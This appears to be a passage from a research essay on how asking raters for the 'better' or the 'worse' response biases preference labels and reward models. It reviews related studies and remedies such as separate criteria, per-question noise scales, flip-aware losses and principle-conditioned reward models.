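In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or word fragment), about 128,000 or 256,000 answers per model. They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

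The scores for "best" and "greatest" were very similar, but those for "worst" were not simply the reverse. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. For "best", scores separated positive words more sharply than negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", they separated negative words more sharply on average, but in only five of the ten models.

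Christian and colleagues compare this with Shafir's holiday problem. They suggest that asking raters for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, where the models need to recognise harm.

The idea that asking for the worse response makes a reward model more sensitive to bad responses is a conjecture, and their experiment doesn't test it. They changed the question users asked the chatbot, not the question raters answered. A good answer to "what is the worst thing ever?" needn't be a bad answer to the opposite question, and a fragment of computer code is a poor reply to both. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, asking for the worse response could have this effect only if it changed the raters' labels. A simpler explanation for low sensitivity to bad responses is that preference data may contain few comparisons between two bad responses, in which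 case developers should collect more of them, whichever question they ask.

He and colleagues measured how annotation instructions affect a trained model. A language model scored responses under six prompts, and for each prompt they used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs. Before DPO, the model averaged 34.03 across five benchmarks. Training on scores from the prompt that showed one response at a time raised the average to 43.45, and training on scores from the five prompts that showed two responses together raised it to between 40.33 and 41.75. The most elaborate prompt, with detailed guidelines and explanations, did worst.

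The five paired prompts differ by only 1.4 points, which suggests that rewording a comparison has a modest effect on average performance. But none of the prompts asked for the worse response, and a benchmark average could miss a change in how the model weighs thoroughness against safety.

### Changing what raters see

The simplest fix is for a developer to ask every rater for the better response, or every rater for the worse one, and to record the exact wording with the labels. This prevents labels from the two questions from cancelling out or mixing different scales. The labels will still carry the bias of the chosen question, and the developer can't tell how large that bias is from a dataset that uses only one question.

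Bellibatlu's benchmark now automatically checks that both wordings in a pair ask for the same answer in the same direction. This check would have caught the reversed question in the first version, and all 20 of the benchmark's wordings pass it. Nobody has measured whether such a check improves a reward model.

Another remedy is to name both responses in the answer options. Wang and colleagues offered raters options such as "Response 1 is much better than Response 2", with the symbols "A >>> B" beside it. A rater who reads the whole option is unlikely to choose the wrong response by accident. The average rating in their data was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so raters showed almost no overall preference for either position. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare these options with a bare "which is better?", so the benefit of the wording is untested. Naming both responses should reduce reversal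 errors, but it wouldn't address compatibility, because a rater who understands the options perfectly may still look for merits when every option contains the word "better".

Developers can also ask about each criterion separately. Besides the overall comparison, Wang and colleagues collected yes-or-no answers about single responses, such as whether a response "contains incorrect information" or leaves out key information. *RLBFF* (2025) turned these answers into a test for reward models, keeping only those that all three raters agreed on. For the shower-head pair, the long response would fail on incorrect information and the short one might fail on missing information. The developer, instead of the rater, would then decide how much each failure counts.

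This makes the weights explicit, but the choice of criteria can reintroduce polarity. All seven questions in *RLBFF* are about faults, such as repetition, irrelevance and awkward phrasing. A score built only from them would give a response no credit for an unusually good idea. The evidence for separate criteria is better than the evidence for the other changes to the question, because Ji and colleagues' models improved more with separate labels, though the training methods also differed.

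The only remedy that measures the problem is to ask both questions on a sample and publish the complementarity sum. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend including a small subset of repeated or reworded items in every preference dataset. They leave open how large the subset must be and whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

For the complementarity sum, a developer could pick 2,000 pairs, decide in advance which response in each is enriched, and have one rater answer each question about each pair. That would take 4,000 judgments, about 3% of what Wang and colleagues collected for their dataset, and give about an 80% chance of detecting an average excess of 4.4 points. Some raters should answer the same question twice, because people contradict themselves even on trivial content. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same reply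 to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### Changing the reward model

If the labels already exist, the developer can make the model account for which question each annotator was asked. The simplest way is to give each question its own noise scale, a number that multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores before the logistic function is applied. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested separate scales for different kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations. They estimated each scale by giving people a known goal and measuring how reliably their feedback matched it.

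In simulated navigation puzzles, the fitted scales worked better than a default value when the feedback was noisy. They also helped with some systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, but not with over-optimism. They often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias. In a study with seven users, fitting helped with demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference to comparisons, which were easy. Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low value when the scale is uncertain, because overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

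None of their experiments involved language models or reversed questions, but the method fits accentuation, which shrinks every gap by the same factor. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar scale for individual raters, with 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who labels at random. A positive scale can't correct for compatibility, because multiplying by a positive number can't turn a lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.4.

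Reversal errors call for a method that looks for flipped labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing suspected wrong labels, and softening others so that they are treated as less certain, reduced the influence of incorrect and ambiguous preferences on a reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) includes the probability of a flip in the loss, and proves that with enough data this recovers the model that clean labels would have produced. Its guarantee of fast convergence holds only if the reward model is already accurate.

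These methods assume that each flipped label has replaced a correct one. But a rater who rejects the long response because of the bleach has made no mistake, even if most raters who were asked for the better response chose it. A method that treated the "better" labels as clean might change that rater's label to match them and hide the disagreement.

Modeling compatibility requires a reward model that can learn different weights for each question. Sun and colleagues came close by giving the reward model a written judging principle along with the prompt and the response. A language model labeled the training pairs according to the same principles, some of which the researchers randomly replaced with negative versions. They found that the negative versions helped the reward model follow prohibitions, and they could then discourage habits such as self-praise by writing a new principle, without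 collecting new labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) also takes principles as input and reports following them about as well as GPT-4.1.

Neither project tested "better" against "worse", and Sun and colleagues' negative principles aren't exact opposites of their positive ones. For example, the positive version of "concise" asks for an efficient answer, while the negative version asks for one that avoids the question. But a developer with labels from both questions could give the reward model the question in place of a principle, and the model could learn to prefer the long response under one question and the shorter response under the other. The developer would still have to choose which question the reward model answers when it trains the chatbot, and that choice would determine how much good advice makes up for a dangerous mistake.
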